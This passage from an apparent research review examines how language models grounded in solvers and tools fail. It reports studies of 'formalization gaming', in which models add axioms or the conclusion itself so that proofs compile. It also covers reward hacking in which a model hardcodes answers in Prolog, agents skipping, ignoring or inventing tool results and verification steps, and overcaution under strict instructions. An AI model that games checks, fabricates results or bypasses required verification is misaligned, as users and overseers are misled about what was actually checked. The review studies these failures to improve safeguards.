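TGComplete did not fill a gap when it found no adequate support. With 40% of the facts deleted, 24.4% of the facts it rejected on CWQ and 50.2% on WebQSP were correct. It restored fewer of the deleted facts than Generate-on-Graph (6.5% compared with 8.8% on CWQ, and 4.7% compared with 5.9% on WebQSP), but a larger share of the facts it accepted exactly matched a deleted one (15.2% compared with 2.6% on CWQ, and 21.4% compared with 13.5% on WebQSP).

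These figures are hard to reconcile, because TGComplete has the lower recall, yet its exact matches on CWQ work out to about 24 facts, compared with about 13 for Generate-on-Graph. The recall figures were presumably counted differently, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Kang and colleagues credit the better precision to verification, but TGComplete also drew its candidates from a different source, which could explain some of the gain.

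Abstaining had no detectable effect on the final answers. TGComplete answered between 38% and 68% of the questions correctly, depending on the graph, and none of its differences from Generate-on-Graph was statistically significant. To explain this, the researchers examined how each correct answer could be reached with 40% of the facts deleted.

| Method and test | Reachable through facts in the graph | Needs an unsupported restored fact | Not reachable in the graph |
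|---|---|---|---|
| Generate-on-Graph, CWQ | 66.1% | 3.4% | 30.5% |
| Generate-on-Graph, WebQSP | 80.7% | 4.7% | 14.6% |
| TGComplete, CWQ | 66.1% | 4.3% | 29.6% |
| TGComplete, WebQSP | 79.5% | 8.8% | 11.7% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that 95–97% of correct answers did not depend on any unsupported restored fact. This range, the sum of the first and last columns, holds for three of the four rows. In the fourth, TGComplete on WebQSP, the figure is 91.2%.

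The last column makes this result less reassuring, because up to 30% of the correct answers could not be reached through the graph even with the restored facts. The model must have supplied those answers directly from its parametric memory, so they avoid unsupported facts in the graph only because they do not use the graph at all. For the answers in the first column, the existence of a path does not prove that the model used it.

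Abstaining did little harm here because most answers were available some other way. Adding back all the facts TGComplete had rejected made the right answer reachable for only 2.7% of the questions it had answered wrongly on CWQ and 5.3% on WebQSP. In a pharmacy, a missing interaction between drugs A and B may not be available any other way, so leaving the gap open helps Maria only if the assistant also passes her prescription to a pharmacist.

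### Questions that the material covers in part

A store often covers only part of a question. Mohammadi tested how models handle this in a small pilot, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (November 2026). The models answered three-part questions using short passages of reference material rather than a formal store. For example, a student might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires, and whether an average of 70% is enough, but the material would cover only the first two.

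Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the models to answer only from the material and to say where it did not cover part of the question. The rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama. But Llama now also declined to answer 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

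The remaining errors were mostly overstatements. When the material stated that most programmes require a score of 6.5, a model might answer that the required score is 6.5. A symbolic layer would not necessarily prevent this, because even when the solver's result is exact, the model can drop a "most" or a "may" when it puts that result into a sentence.

This was a very small study, with 30 cases built from five scenarios, two fairly weak models and a single author who wrote the cases, the scoring rules and the human labels. The figures also depend on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the original scoring, including of its own answers. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored the same answers, the rates of unsupported claims were 85% and 93% without the instruction and 2% and 9% with it. Even with the instruction, Sonnet marked overstatements or other additions in 17% and 19% of the covered parts. The instruction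 greatly reduced gap-filling under both judges, but a prompt cannot rule it out the way a gate can.

### When Google's store had no data

An early attempt to ground a model in a large store ran into the same problem. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) connected Google's DataGemma models to Data Commons, a collection of more than 250 billion public statistics. In one version, the model wrote a plain-English question beside each number in its answer. A program turned the question into a database query, and the user saw the retrieved figure next to the model's own.

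The team tried 101 queries, nearly all about public statistics. Data Commons had no relevant dataset for 30.0% of the smaller model's 793 questions and 36.6% of the larger model's 407. The paper reports that 23–24% of questions got any response, but its own counts of retrieved statistics imply 46% and 28%.

In a second version, one model requested tables and another wrote the answer from them. Only 24 to 29 of the 101 answers used statistics from Data Commons. Missing datasets accounted for 37.5% and 43.1% of the rest, and incomplete or incorrect questions from the model accounted for most of the others.

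The gaps also caused wrong answers. In the first version, the retrieved figure was right only about 58% of the time. Data Commons misinterpreted the question for 26.5% of the figures with the smaller model and 21.1% with the larger. It often returned a related statistic because it lacked the right one. This can be worse than no answer, since the user sees a real number from a real source. The retrieved figures were still more accurate than the models' own, which were right only 5% and 17% of the time.

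Data Commons has since added a way to avoid some of these errors. Google Cloud describes an "availability API" that lets a program check which variables and dates exist before it requests any values. A system could use it to abstain when the statistic it needs is absent, instead of accepting the nearest substitute. The system would still need to know exactly which statistic the user meant.

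## Can the query misstate the question?

Even a complete store is little use if the query doesn't match the question. A solver works only on formulas, so if a translation changes the meaning of a rule or question, a sound solver returns a correct answer to the changed version, along with a valid derivation. Code can therefore run without errors even when the formalization is unfaithful. A formalization is faithful if it is true in exactly the same situations as the original sentence, on at least one reading that the sentence allows.

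### One rule, two translations

Suppose Maria's pharmacy has the rule "We refill a prescription only if a doctor has reviewed it this year." Here are two formalizations in the notation of Amazon's checker:

```
(=> mayRefill reviewed)     ; faithful
(=> reviewed mayRefill)     ; unfaithful
```

The first makes a review necessary for a refill, and the second makes a review sufficient. Maria's doctor reviewed her prescription in March and decided to stop the drug. The assistant approves a refill only if the solver can derive `mayRefill`, and it passes unsettled cases to a pharmacist.

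| Translation | Reviewed this year | Not reviewed this year |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Unsettled, goes to a pharmacist | No refill |
| Unfaithful | Refill approved | Unsettled, goes to a pharmacist |

Under the second translation, Maria gets a drug that her doctor has stopped, even though the solver has made no mistake in either row. Most reviewed prescriptions are still current, so the unfaithful rule gives the right result for most patients, and a test on ordinary cases could easily miss the error.

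### Well formed but wrong

In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) measured how often a translation has the right form but the wrong meaning. They asked models to translate descriptions of simple planning tasks, such as stacking blocks or carrying balls between rooms, into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Two PDDL files can look different and still describe the same task. Their program therefore turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, adds whatever must be true in every reachable goal state, and tests whether the graph has the same structure as the reference file's graph.

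GPT-4o's translations had valid syntax 96.1% of the time and described a task that a planner could solve 94.4% of the time, but they described the right task only 24.8% of the time. In about seven cases out of ten, a planner would have found a working plan for the wrong problem.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports that 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on this benchmark were correct. GPT-4o scored 24.8%, and Gemma 2 27B, a smaller Google model, scored 34.2% after extra training on such examples. Both models date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. Some of the errors were also less serious than the scores suggest. The models kept adding type labels to objects in tasks that have no types, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored those labels.

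For temporal logic, which expresses rules about order and time, the survey's figures range from 44% to 86%, depending on how the system resolved ambiguity. Two of the five temporal-logic translators in the survey date from 2023. The survey gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest certainty rating.

### Errors that make a proof succeed

An unfaithful translation can block a proof that should exist, in which case the system usually reports that it cannot settle the question. It can also allow a proof that should not exist, so that the system certifies a false answer. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) treats the first as a failure of capability and uses "formalization gaming" for unfaithful translations whose errors let a proof compile that would not compile under a faithful translation. The definition depends only on the effect, so it includes unintentional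 errors that happen to help the proof.

Their taxonomy has four kinds of error. A mistranslation changes what a premise means, for example by reversing an "if" or writing "some" for "all". A fabrication adds an axiom (a statement that Lean accepts without proof) that is not in the premises. The crudest version adds the conclusion itself. An omission drops a premise or a condition. A contradiction makes the axioms inconsistent, so any statement can be proved from them.

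GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 each received 303 logic problems in English. For each problem, the model had to translate the premises and conclusion into Lean 4, prove the conclusion or its negation, and answer true, false or uncertain. If the code failed to compile, the model got the error message and could try again.

In one arrangement, the model wrote the axioms and the proof together under three conditions. In the first, it could choose its answer freely. In the second, it had to prove a given answer or report failure. The third added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. Kim and colleagues ran the last two conditions both with a conclusion as the given answer and with its negation, because a model that proves both has either changed its translation or started from contradictory premises. In the other arrangement, the model first wrote only the axioms and the theorem, then received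 them back with instructions to supply a proof and change nothing else.

The researchers ran every condition three times and flagged wrong answers, altered axioms and proofs in both directions. Claude Opus 4.5 then classified the flagged cases.

| Kind of error | Wrong answers, written in one pass | Proofs against the right answer where both directions succeeded | Axioms GPT-5 added in the second stage |
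|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 16 | 17 | 89 |
| Mistranslation | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Omission | not listed | 6 | 0 |
| Contradiction | not listed | not listed | 12 |
| Other | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All unfaithful cases | 29 | 27 | 103 |

When the models wrote everything in one pass, gaming was rare. When they could choose their answer freely, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers were correct, and when told to prove a false statement, they mostly reported failure. The judge found an unfaithful translation behind 29 of 124 wrong answers. The share was 17 of 49 with the hint and 12 of 75 without it, so pressure to find a proof may have had some effect.

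The other 95 wrong answers are odd, because a valid proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer. Some probably reflect bad answer keys or ambiguous questions, and others may be mistranslations that the judge missed. Seven problems had contradictory premises, such as a story in which James both works in the lab and does not work there.

Splitting the task into two stages changed how the models failed. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, against its instructions. Of the 105 additions that the judge classified, 59 were the conclusion itself. This tended to happen after a first proof attempt failed. A program can find such additions by comparing the two stages. CPUNeSy's barrier is built to stop them by rejecting any fact that only a rule may conclude. DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once. Its errors were mostly in the first stage, where there was no earlier version to compare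 with.

One problem shows both habits. Its premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and its conclusion is that the United States won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. The problem doesn't state that those Olympics took place in Tokyo. GPT-5 correctly translated the premise as a claim about a place, failed to derive the conclusion, and added it as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a claim about the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", and gave the correct answer, "true".

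The judge missed DeepSeek's substitution, and a test that scores only answers would miss it too. The judge also missed an error in another problem, where DeepSeek turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand, they found six errors it had missed and several equivalent formulas it had wrongly flagged. They checked only a sample of the correct answers, so their finding that gaming is rare applies mainly to errors that left a visible sign.

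### Comparing independent translations

One remedy is to translate the same sentence several times and look for disagreement, as Amazon's checker does with its three translators. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, use the same idea to find ambiguous sentences. Their system, VERIMED, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times. If C stands for background facts, such as that flow rates are never negative, two translations A and B agree when

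C ∧ A ∧ ¬B and C ∧ B ∧ ¬A are both unsatisfiable,

which means that no state of the machine satisfies one and violates the other. If they disagree, the solver returns a state that separates them.

VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. One sets the limit for air in the blood line at 0.2 mL for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min", and the next sets it at 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min". The translations disagreed at exactly 200 mL/min, which appears in both ranges. This is a real defect in the text that a human reader could easily miss.

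But translations can share a mistake, as they did in the CPUNeSy experiments. If all five translations of the refill rule reverse the "only if", VERIMED flags nothing. Using different models should reduce shared mistakes, though models trained on similar text may still mistranslate a sentence in similar ways.

### Translating back into English

Another check turns the formula back into English, translates that English into a new formula, and uses the solver to determine whether the two formulas are equivalent. All 64 dialysis requirements passed, including the 12 whose independent translations had disagreed.

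The refill rule shows why passing the test is weak evidence that a formula is faithful. The unfaithful formula becomes "If a doctor has reviewed the prescription this year, we may refill it." This describes the formula accurately, so a good translator produces the same formula again and the test succeeds. The solver never compares anything with the pharmacy's original sentence.

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, tested the round trip on correct formulas and on formulas they had altered in one place, for example by deleting a condition or swapping "all" for "some". On sentences from one public benchmark, it accepted 90.3% of the correct formulas but rejected only 22.0% of the altered ones. On a set of long sentences that they wrote to be difficult, it rejected almost everything, including 99.1% of the correct formulas. Asking a model directly whether a formula matched its sentence worked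 better on the public benchmark, but on the long sentences the best model accepted half of the altered formulas. All the models had at most about 7 billion parameters. Larger ones would presumably do better, but the round trip would still make the same comparison.

### Trying concrete cases

Raza and Milic-Frayling (2025), in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, test formal conditions on examples, much as people check an equation by putting numbers into it. In their method, Semantic Self-Verification, a model writes two examples for each condition in a problem, one that should be allowed and one that should be forbidden. A solver then tests whether the formal condition allows the first and rules out the second.

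For the refill rule, the allowed example could be the pharmacy refilling a reviewed prescription, and the forbidden example could be the pharmacy refilling an unreviewed one. The faithful formula passes both tests. The reversed formula fails the second because it does not restrict unreviewed prescriptions. So this method catches an error that agreement and back-translation can miss.

It does not catch every version of that error. Suppose the translator writes that a refill is allowed if *and only if* there was a review:

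```
(= mayRefill reviewed)
```

This also passes both tests, and Maria still gets the drug her doctor stopped. A third example, a reviewed prescription that the pharmacy rightly refuses, would expose the mistake.

With GPT-4, an older model, every answer the method verified on five sets of reasoning problems was correct, after the researchers fixed some wrong answer keys. Before those fixes, precision on the hardest set was 94%. The method verified between 21.7% and 75.2% of the answers, depending on the set. The lowest rate, on law school admission questions, amounts to about 50 verified answers. With so few, a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6% at the 95% confidence level.

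With the weaker GPT-3.5, five of the roughly 120 answers that passed the tests were wrong. In two cases the examples did not test enough. One of these translations merged "nice" and "kind" into a single property, and no example described someone who was nice but unkind. Two other programs contained conditions that did not belong. In the last case, the model translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the program and the test, so the two matched. Raza and Milic-Frayling expect such errors to become rarer as models improve. More examples per condition would help with some of them, but a mistake that the program and its tests share will still pass.

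### Readings from a grammar

Clark and Katz avoid shared mistakes by comparing the model's formula with readings that don't come from a language model. Their system parses the sentence with a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand, and derives the logical readings the grammar permits. For instance, "Every student read a book" can mean that all the students read the same book or that each read a possibly different one. An SMT solver then checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of these readings. If the system cannot finish the search, it abstains.

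This approach caught every altered formula in the researchers' tests. The researchers also used it with a solver that answered questions from translated premises, releasing an answer only if the approach had certified every premise and the question itself.

| Benchmark | No gate: questions answered correctly | No gate: share of answers that were right | Gate: questions answered correctly | Gate: share of answers that were right |
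|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 76.5% | 85.2% | 25.5% | 100% |
| RuleTaker | 85.3% | 88.4% | 70.2% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 51.1% | 98.6% | 56.7% | 100% |

The benchmarks use simple, regular English. For each one, the researchers built a set of interpretation rules with help from a language model and tested the rules on some of the benchmark's own cases. Real policies would be harder to interpret. The logic also has no arithmetic, so it probably couldn't express a limit on air volume.

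A few wrong translations still passed. For sentences of the form "Some A is not P", the system certified formulas that mean "No A is P", because the grammar technically permits that reading. Read this way, "Some staff are not licensed to dispense" would bar all staff from dispensing. Clark and Katz concede that speakers would not ordinarily mean this, but report that accuracy rises to 100% if such cases count as genuinely ambiguous. Counting them that way may be reasonable given the grammar, but it would not help a pharmacy that had to enforce the rule.

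### Asking a person

When a sentence really has two meanings, someone with authority over the rule has to choose between them. A solver can make this easier by presenting the choice as a concrete case. Few engineers would want to compare five formulas, but most could say whether the air limit at exactly 200 mL/min is 0.2 or 0.3 mL.

When translations of a requirement disagree, VERIMED has a model rewrite the requirement until all five translations agree, and the user then reviews the new text. After this step, none of the 64 requirements produced conflicting translations. Some of the rewrites that Hall and Eiers list do more than clarify the requirement.

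| Original requirement | After the model's rewrite |
|---|---|
| A pump gives the anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume" | "At exactly the set rate"; the set volume has gone |
| The blood pump "cannot be started anymore" after a certain point | It cannot be "started or kept running" |
| The 0.3 mL air limit applies from 200 to 400 mL/min | It applies only above 200 mL/min |

The first rewrite removes an option, and the second adds a duty to stop a pump that is already running. The third applies the stricter limit at the boundary and may well be what the manufacturer wanted. The translations agree in all three cases because the new sentences are clearer, but clearer sentences are not necessarily faithful to the old ones. Hall and Eiers state that their tests are only proxies for faithfulness and that experts should review the results before any safety-critical use.

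In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) studied whether people can spot unfaithful translations without reading formal code. Undergraduates wrote linear algebra proofs in ordinary language. The system translated each step into Lean, tried to prove it, and showed the student an English version of the Lean statement. The component that wrote this English had no access to the student's text, so it could not just repeat what the student wrote. Unlike the automatic round trip, this process ended with the student comparing the English version with what they had meant.

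Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and for 22 of 117 incorrect ones, a rate about eleven times as high. The system retried each translation until Lean accepted it. For example, if a student forgot to transpose a matrix, Lean rejected the statement because the dimensions did not match, and the model fixed the mistake so the code would compile. This happened in 12 cases, although the prompt told the model to preserve errors. The system could then prove the corrected step and mark the student's wrong step green. Retrying until the code compiled was enough to cause this, even though nothing in the setup rewarded the model for a successful proof.

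The students' judgment matched the experts' on 83% of the unfaithful steps. In 11 revisions, a student found a slip because the English version differed from what they had written. Students looked first at the steps with error messages. In three cases they overlooked an unfaithful translation and wasted a revision, usually because the system had marked the step as correct. The students were checking their own sentences in a subject they were studying, and an interviewer asked them about each translation, so a clerk reviewing someone else's policy might do worse.

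## Do models go around the symbolic layer?

A complete store and a faithful query help only if the model's decision depends on them. A model can bypass them in four ways. Few researchers have measured these bypasses in models that call a formal solver, so most of the evidence comes from models that call ordinary tools, such as databases and lookup services.

| Form of bypass | In Maria's pharmacy | What an auditor finds in the log |
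|---|---|---|
| No query | The assistant approves drug B from memory | No query |
| Query after the answer is settled | The assistant decides to approve, then writes a query that is bound to agree | A query and a matching result |
| Ignored result | The solver returns "conflict" and the assistant approves anyway | A result that contradicts the decision |
| Invented result | The assistant reports a passed check that never ran | No result, or a different one |

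Only a query written after the answer is settled leaves a log with nothing out of place.

### How often models skip, ignore or invent

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, all of which required a tool. Each tool returned a made-up value that differed from the one a model would probably remember, so an answer from memory would be easy to identify. A program and two language models classified every response by majority vote. The table gives the percentages for five of the models.

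| Model | Used the result | Made no valid call | Ignored the result | Added invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 (the best) | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (the worst) | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 |

For nearly all the models, most failures came from not calling the tool. This is the easiest failure to prevent, because a gate can refuse any answer that arrives without a query. Catching an ignored result is harder because it requires comparing the answer with the result. By the program's stricter classification, the typical model ignored 12.2% of results in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered stock prices and similar figures compete with the tool's value, though the test cannot show where a substituted number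 came from.

The categories also overlap. Two smaller models that Soni left out of the main results made no valid calls at all, yet several of their answers named a tool as the source and gave plausible values. Soni counts these as skipped calls, but a reader would see an invented result. (A fault in the software that reads the calls may have contributed in one of the two.)

Skipped queries are also easy to leave out of a measurement. *PRIOR* (2026), for example, graded tool use only in runs where the model attempted a call, and acknowledges that this leaves out questions where the model should have used a tool but never tried to.

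### A program that only states the answer

The clearest case of a query written after the answer is settled comes from a training experiment. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to solve school arithmetic problems by writing Prolog programs. In this method, the model writes several responses to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

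The most accurate version solved 89.87% of 375 problems. Only 1.60% of its outputs, or six programs, had what the researchers count as real program structure. In one problem, Louise needs 60 cakes and has baked half of them. Today she bakes half of the rest, and tomorrow she will bake a third of what then remains. The model worked out in words that 10 cakes would be left, and then wrote this program:

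```
solve(C) :-
    C = 10.
```

Prolog ran the program and returned 10. A log would show a successful run with a valid derivation, but the derivation consists of the model's own answer, so an auditor can't learn anything about the cakes by reading the program.

Rewarding only the final answer is enough to produce this. The simplest of the three reward schemes gave a program 2 points for the right number, 1 point for a wrong number and half a point for running without producing a number. It also gave small bonuses for formatting and for typical Prolog syntax, which even a program like Louise's contains. A program that recorded the 60 cakes and derived the rest would have earned no more for correctness than `C = 10`.

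A full program also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time when it reasons in words and 70% of the time when it writes everything in Prolog. Its average reward for correctness is then

in words: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9

in Prolog: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7.

Training therefore pushes the model towards words. Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to encourage. A comparison supports their explanation. When they trained the same model, with the same prompt, to imitate reference programs, 66.13% of its outputs had real structure, but it solved only 65.07% of the problems.

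The prompts may have contributed too. The template in the most basic one has the program set X directly to the "final numeric answer", which seems to encourage a bypass. But the most accurate version used a different prompt, with an instruction to define any intermediate values the model needed as separate facts, and the model rarely followed it.

### Does structure have to cost accuracy?

The researchers tried each of the three reward schemes with four prompts. The second scheme added points for resembling a reference program. The third also rewarded named facts and arithmetic constraints, but cut that part of the reward by 80% if the program simply stated the answer. The "basic" prompt asked for little more than reasoning and code. The "structured" prompt asked for numbered steps and a set layout. The "declarative" prompt required a named fact for every number in the problem, and the "reflective"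 prompt told the model to review its reasoning before writing the program.

Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved, followed by the percentage of programs with real structure. The model had up to 20 tries per problem and stopped at the first program that returned a number, right or wrong.

| Prompt | Answer and format | Plus similarity | Plus structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85.33 / 0.27 | 84.53 / 0.27 | 82.93 / 0.00 |
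| Structured | 89.87 / 1.60 | 84.53 / 3.20 | 83.73 / 89.60 |
| Declarative | 66.93 / 94.67 | 73.60 / 92.53 | 62.40 / 90.40 |
| Reflective | 88.53 / 1.33 | 88.27 / 0.27 | 87.73 / 91.47 |

Mellgren and colleagues conclude that accuracy trades off against auditability. They illustrate this with the declarative prompt, which had an accuracy between 62% and 74%. But that prompt did badly under every reward scheme, including the one that didn't reward structure, so most of the loss probably comes from the prompt.

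With the reflective prompt, however, rewarding structure raised the share of structured programs from 1.33% to 91.47% and reduced the number of correct answers by three out of 375. The model solved eight fewer problems this way than in the most accurate setting, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The loss of accuracy from rewarding structure is clearer when the model gets only one try. With the structured prompt, the reward lowered accuracy from 85.33% to 64.27%. With the reflective prompt, accuracy fell only from 74.40% to 72.00%, but this was still 13 points below the best single-try result, and only 76.27% of the programs had structure. The researchers trained each combination only once and did not run the reflective version on the official test set. The trade-off between structure and accuracy appeared in several settings, but one of the twelve combinations nearly avoided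 it, which suggests that better prompts and rewards could reduce it.

The structure measure itself is crude. A program passes if it contains at least one fact or rule besides `solve` and at least one arithmetic constraint in braces. This invented program would pass:

```
cakes_needed(60).
solve(C) :- {C = 10}.
```

The first line has no effect on the answer. The third reward scheme penalised this kind of program during training, but the reported measure does not, so some of the 91.47% may be programs like this one. The measure can also be too strict. In another run, the model used the single constraint `{X = 36 - (0.25 * 36 + 0.50 * 36)}` to calculate how many of 36 pets were bunnies. Prolog did the arithmetic and anyone can check it, but the program fails the measure because it has no separate facts.

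The measure also doesn't test whether the facts are right. One structured program about a fast-food worker begins with `working_days(Walter, 5)`. The capital letter makes `Walter` a variable, so this line means that *everybody* works five days. The mistake is harmless here because the problem has only one worker, but it would matter if there were two.

### Deciding before reasoning

Louise's answer was already complete in the text before the program began. Often a decision leaves no such trace in the text, so Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied the internal activations of two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They trained a simple classifier to predict from these activations whether a model would call a tool. Given one case where the model went on to call a tool and one where it didn't, the classifier scored the first higher more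 than 90% of the time, using only activations from before the model had written any reasoning.

That result alone is weak evidence of a premature decision, because the question often makes it obvious whether a tool is needed. The second experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers altered the activations to push the models towards or away from calling a tool, and at the strongest setting this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning often justified the altered decision instead of resisting it. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool controlled the volume. Qwen normally explained that it could not play music, but after the change it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

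Esakkiraja and colleagues studied only the choice to call a tool, not the answer to the question. Their experiment makes it plausible that a model could settle on an answer before writing a query to match it, but it does not measure how often that happens. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), the researchers put a similar internal signal to use. When it indicated that a tool was necessary, they started the model's response with a sentence saying so.

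### When the required check is unavailable

An agent should stop if it cannot run a check that its instructions require. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. An agent can properly complete one task in each pair. The other task has a single change, such as a missing detail, conflicting evidence or a broken tool, that should make the agent refuse or ask for clarification. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly.

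The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this for 59.5% of the pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should complete but on only 59.1% of those they should decline.

Only one of the eight kinds of problem in these totals is a missing or unsuitable tool. It was the easiest kind, averaging about 67%. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined every task of this kind whose normal version they had completed.

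In a disaster-relief task, the agent had to verify that supplies were available before requesting them, but the researchers had removed the verification tool. Gemini 3 Flash called no tools. It made up quantities, including 1,200 bottles of water and 450 emergency medical kits, and gave the number of a request it had never submitted. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to go ahead. Among the 25 cases the researchers describe in detail, only Gemini 3 Flash invented a whole procedure, so this case is a poor guide to how often that happens.

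Going ahead after a failed check seems to be more common. In another task, the agent had to verify the traveller before cancelling a trip, but the verification tool returned only errors. Of the seven models listed for this case, only GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 refused to cancel. GPT-5.5 cancelled after five failed attempts to verify, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cancelled after errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cancelled without trying to verify. Claude Opus 4.7 looked up the traveller's account record and treated that as verification, replacing the required check with one of its own, though a person might have done the same. A gate like LeanGuard would have blocked all five cancellations if its policy had included the verification requirement.

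In 74% of failures on tasks where the warning appeared only during the work, the agent had already received the tool result that should have stopped it. Stricter instructions helped some models and harmed others. A firm instruction to verify everything before acting raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 40.1% to 62.9% of pairs, but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's from 59.1% to 51.2% because Opus then refused too many legitimate tasks. The researchers wrote that instruction with the test's categories in mind, so an ordinary company's instructions might help less.

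### Invented results can come from the software

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how often 13 models reported a tool's result when no tool had run. The tools simulated calendars, weather services, medical records and shops. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes 3 (8 billion parameters). These are low estimates because the program that counted the cases missed about a third of those that a language model flagged.

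The software that ran the models caused much of the bypassing. It let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same response, then ended the run without executing the call. The model had only guessed what the tool would return. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model used no tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with the standard tool-calling interface. The figures therefore reflect both the models and this particular software. Gurram notes that rejecting any answer that follows an unexecuted call would remove much of the problem.

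Ordinary scoring can hide such inventions. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% on a test that counted an answer as correct if it shared certain words with a reference text. It scored 5.6% when a program compared each run with the correct tool results. The model had run no tools in 94% of these tasks, but its answers mentioned the right cities and events.

### Results that look complete

Real tools also fail mid-task. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and introduced nine kinds of fault. They graded 2,100 runs against known answers. They called a run an "honest failure" if the agent reported that it could not get the data or gave no result.

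| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Confident fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| All runs | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% |

The outcome depended more on the kind of fault than on the model. When the system denied permission to read a file, 15.3% of runs ended in fabrication and 78.1% in honest failure. When a tool returned only part of the data without an error, fabrication rose to 38.3%. In one such case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue "across all rows" as $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. Agents rarely questioned partial or garbled data. In 91% of runs where a fault had left the data in that state, they repeated the call at most once.

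Kaynar and colleagues count any wrong or unsupported value that an agent asserts as fact as a fabrication. The agent with the sales table relied on the database's result without noticing that rows were missing, which is closer to a coverage gap than to a bypass. The 17.3% rate therefore overstates how often agents invented something, although a manager who reads the revenue figure is misled whether or not the agent invented it.

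How a tool reports its failure strongly affects whether a model answers honestly. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) put 688 questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash that it could answer only with a tool, and made every tool return something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it asserted a value that the result did not support or blamed a restriction that did not exist. When the tool reported an error, none of the answers were dishonest. When it reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of the answers were dishonest. Some answers treated an empty result as "none", which at the pharmacy would mean "no interaction".

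Overall, 14.10% of the answers were dishonest. The rate fell to 0.87% when Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt requiring the model to declare, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded or failed. This is good evidence that models benefit from an explicit way to report failure, and it suggests that a solver's interface should return different statuses for "false", "unknown" and "the search did not finish". Other models probably share the weakness, since Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, found across seven models that altered tool output caused more trouble than altered requests, tool descriptions or running conditions.

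### What a monitor can catch

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor. Once an error has appeared in a run, a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step and may send the agent a correction. When the agent submits its final answer, ordinary code checks whether any of the main values appear in a tool's output and recalculates simple totals and averages from the retrieved rows. If the answer passes, the monitoring model checks whether it addresses the original question. If any check fails, the agent may revise its answer once.

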